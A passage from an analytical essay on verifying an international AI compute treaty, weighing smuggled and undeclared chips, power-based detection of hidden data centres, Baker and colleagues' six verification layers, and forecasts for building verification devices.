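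The comparison is unfair to Plan A in one way, because the smuggling happened under export controls, with no inspectors in Chinese data centres and few checks after delivery. But it is too favourable in another, because the smuggled chips are already in China and sales records list them somewhere else. If a treaty began tomorrow, China could declare only the chips it had bought legally. A chip register that started with manufacturers' records would show that the smuggled chips were missing, but not where they were. It would therefore be wrong to treat 0.1% as a planning figure, and 1.5% looks more like a good result than a cautious assumption.

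Some secret projects would be detectable from outside by their power use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1.5 million of them would need about a gigawatt before cooling, though newer chips do the same work with less. A gigawatt is a large power plant's output, which is hard to hide at one site. The 90 chips that could break the strict limit would need only about 63 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply. Outside detection is most useful against the largest projects, which matter most, provided the operator doesn't split them between many sites.

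According to 404 Media, Epoch AI estimated that the sites on its public map held 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered by November 2025. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI may just not have mapped it yet, and intelligence agencies presumably know of more sites. But a verifier would need to identify nearly all the large sites before it could call an unexplained one suspicious.

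### More declared chips or fewer

A government can also shrink the untracked share by letting the tracked stock grow. *Additional research for Plan A* explains that the plan lets the declared stock of chips grow quickly while restricting research on algorithms, because new algorithms spread to covert projects but new chips don't. If a secret project stays at 1.5 million H100-equivalents while the world's stock rises from 200 million to 2 billion, its share falls from 0.75% to 0.075%.

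The drawback is that prohibited training at declared sites becomes a bigger problem. With a k of 100, 200 million declared H100-equivalents could do as much prohibited training as 2 million unwatched ones. Two billion could do as much as 20 million, more than ten times the size of the secret project. To hold that figure at 2 million, the verifier would have to make its checks ten times stricter while checking ten times as many chips.

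Tom Davidson, a researcher who has criticised the plan, calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because their owners could quickly switch them to the research the agreement had prevented if it collapsed. *Additional research for Plan A* treats this as a serious concern and suggests a variant that mostly limits compute instead of algorithms, which it says would also be easier to enforce. Such a plan would rely more on finding chips and less on checking their use. Whether chip production grows or is frozen therefore largely determines which kind of monitoring governments need most.

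### Six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three using devices and three using people. They claim that each layer could verify compliance on its own if states fully built it. The last column of this table is an inference from how each layer works.

| Layer | Main weakness, according to Baker and colleagues | Could it expose a chip the verifier never located? |
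|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Severe security problems, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust; older chips may need replacing | Only if the chip has the features and still reports |
| Network taps | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip | No |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running of work | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs trusted clusters | No |
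| Whistleblowers | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Yes |
| Interviews with staff | Depends on whether people can lie undetected | Yes, if the verifier interviews the right people |
| National intelligence | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to check | Yes |

The claim that each layer could suffice alone holds only if each layer is defined broadly. Taps provide no information about untapped chips, so a layer based on taps could verify a treaty by itself only if it included some way of getting every large collection of chips under a tap, which amounts to chip tracking. Baker and colleagues account for this by giving each layer a separate mechanism for each part of the problem, including hidden sites. A government that bought only the taps would have only part of the layer.

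The claim is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own table, where the effectiveness of all three layers that use people is listed as unclear. Whistleblowing, for example, is much weaker against a state that can pick a small, loyal team.

Redundancy still helps a lot, but less at hidden sites. Suppose each layer has an even chance of catching a violation and the layers are independent. At a declared site, all six layers together would catch 98% of violations. At a hidden site, which lacks the devices, the three layers that use people would catch 88%, so a careful cheat would choose the hidden site.

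The layers aren't fully independent either. Taps and sensors probably need trusted clusters to analyse what they record, so a flaw in the clusters' design could disable both. Whistleblower programs and interviews rely on the same employees. Baker and colleagues call the layers only "largely" independent, which seems right, so the real chance of a miss would be higher than the figure from multiplying each layer's chance of a miss.

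Baker and colleagues count satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to the six layers, which is further evidence that outside detection works better as a source of leads than as proof. National intelligence is the layer most like a systematic search for hidden sites, and has the practical advantage that a state may be able to do it without the other side's permission.

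### What governments would have to build, and when

Baker and colleagues expect the device layers to be open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress. Among the problems they list are:

- checking that a finished chip matches its published design, so that the verifier can rule out a hidden flaw
- showing from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work
- detecting code and data written to fool a re-run
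- estimating the best utilisation that a cluster could achieve, so that an operator can't hide work by claiming to be slow
- designing server enclosures that reveal tampering

Solving any of the challenges on this selected list would improve checks at declared sites, raising k in the terms used above, but none would lower the share of chips that nobody has located. This is partly because Baker and colleagues confine the list to the device layers. They also note that their research is unclassified. It would be a mistake for governments to treat the list as a complete research programme.

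Scher and Thiergart's list of work that has to start early is broader. It includes trusted clusters and chips that can do only certain kinds of AI work, but also gathering existing AI chips and the supply chain into fewer places and tracking both. They note that export controls can help by concentrating chips in a few countries, which reduces the number of governments whose cooperation a treaty needs.

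Forecasts for developing the devices are short and come mostly from people who want them built. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that one version of a secure processor attached to each chip could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* gives one to two years for the verification technology in the plan. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that, with a year's notice, governments could securely remove the fast links between groups of chips or limit their bandwidth. A later addition gives a more optimistic assessment of the other measures and predicts prototypes of some within months, including re-computation of outputs and proofs of what a chip holds in its memory.

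None of these forecasts include the time needed to install the devices at hundreds of sites in a country that may not want them there, but inspectors with cameras could start work much sooner.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report led by Ben Harack, takes a similar view of the order of work. It argues that near-term research and state policy can make later agreements easier by reducing the cost of verification and the security concerns it raises. Its agreement with the other two reports is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because their authors overlap. Aaron Scher co-wrote the Oxford report, as did Miles Brundage, who also worked on the six layers.

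The Oxford report also warns that states would face severe political obstacles if they tried to regulate in detail the AI inside mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A drone has no fixed perimeter where inspectors could tap data traffic, and armies will not let rivals inspect their drones closely. Even thorough monitoring of facilities would not cover this use of AI.

Ordinary computers are a smaller concern for now. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, which no government could enlist in secret. The blog adds that the largest successful decentralised training run reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, using AI chips in different places. But if frontier scale means Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that run used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of the treaty proposal's limit.

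Tracking chips will also get harder. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* says the plan assumes that untrackable compute will become feasible in about ten years. According to Astral Codex Ten, production of consumer hardware would double by the mid-2030s on present trends. The options under the plan would then be a cap with tradable permits or a redesign of consumer chips so that they can't train AI.

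If governments can't do everything at once, they should count chips first. A network tap installed two years late can still be used to check everything a site does from then on, but chips that disappeared in the meantime may be impossible to find.
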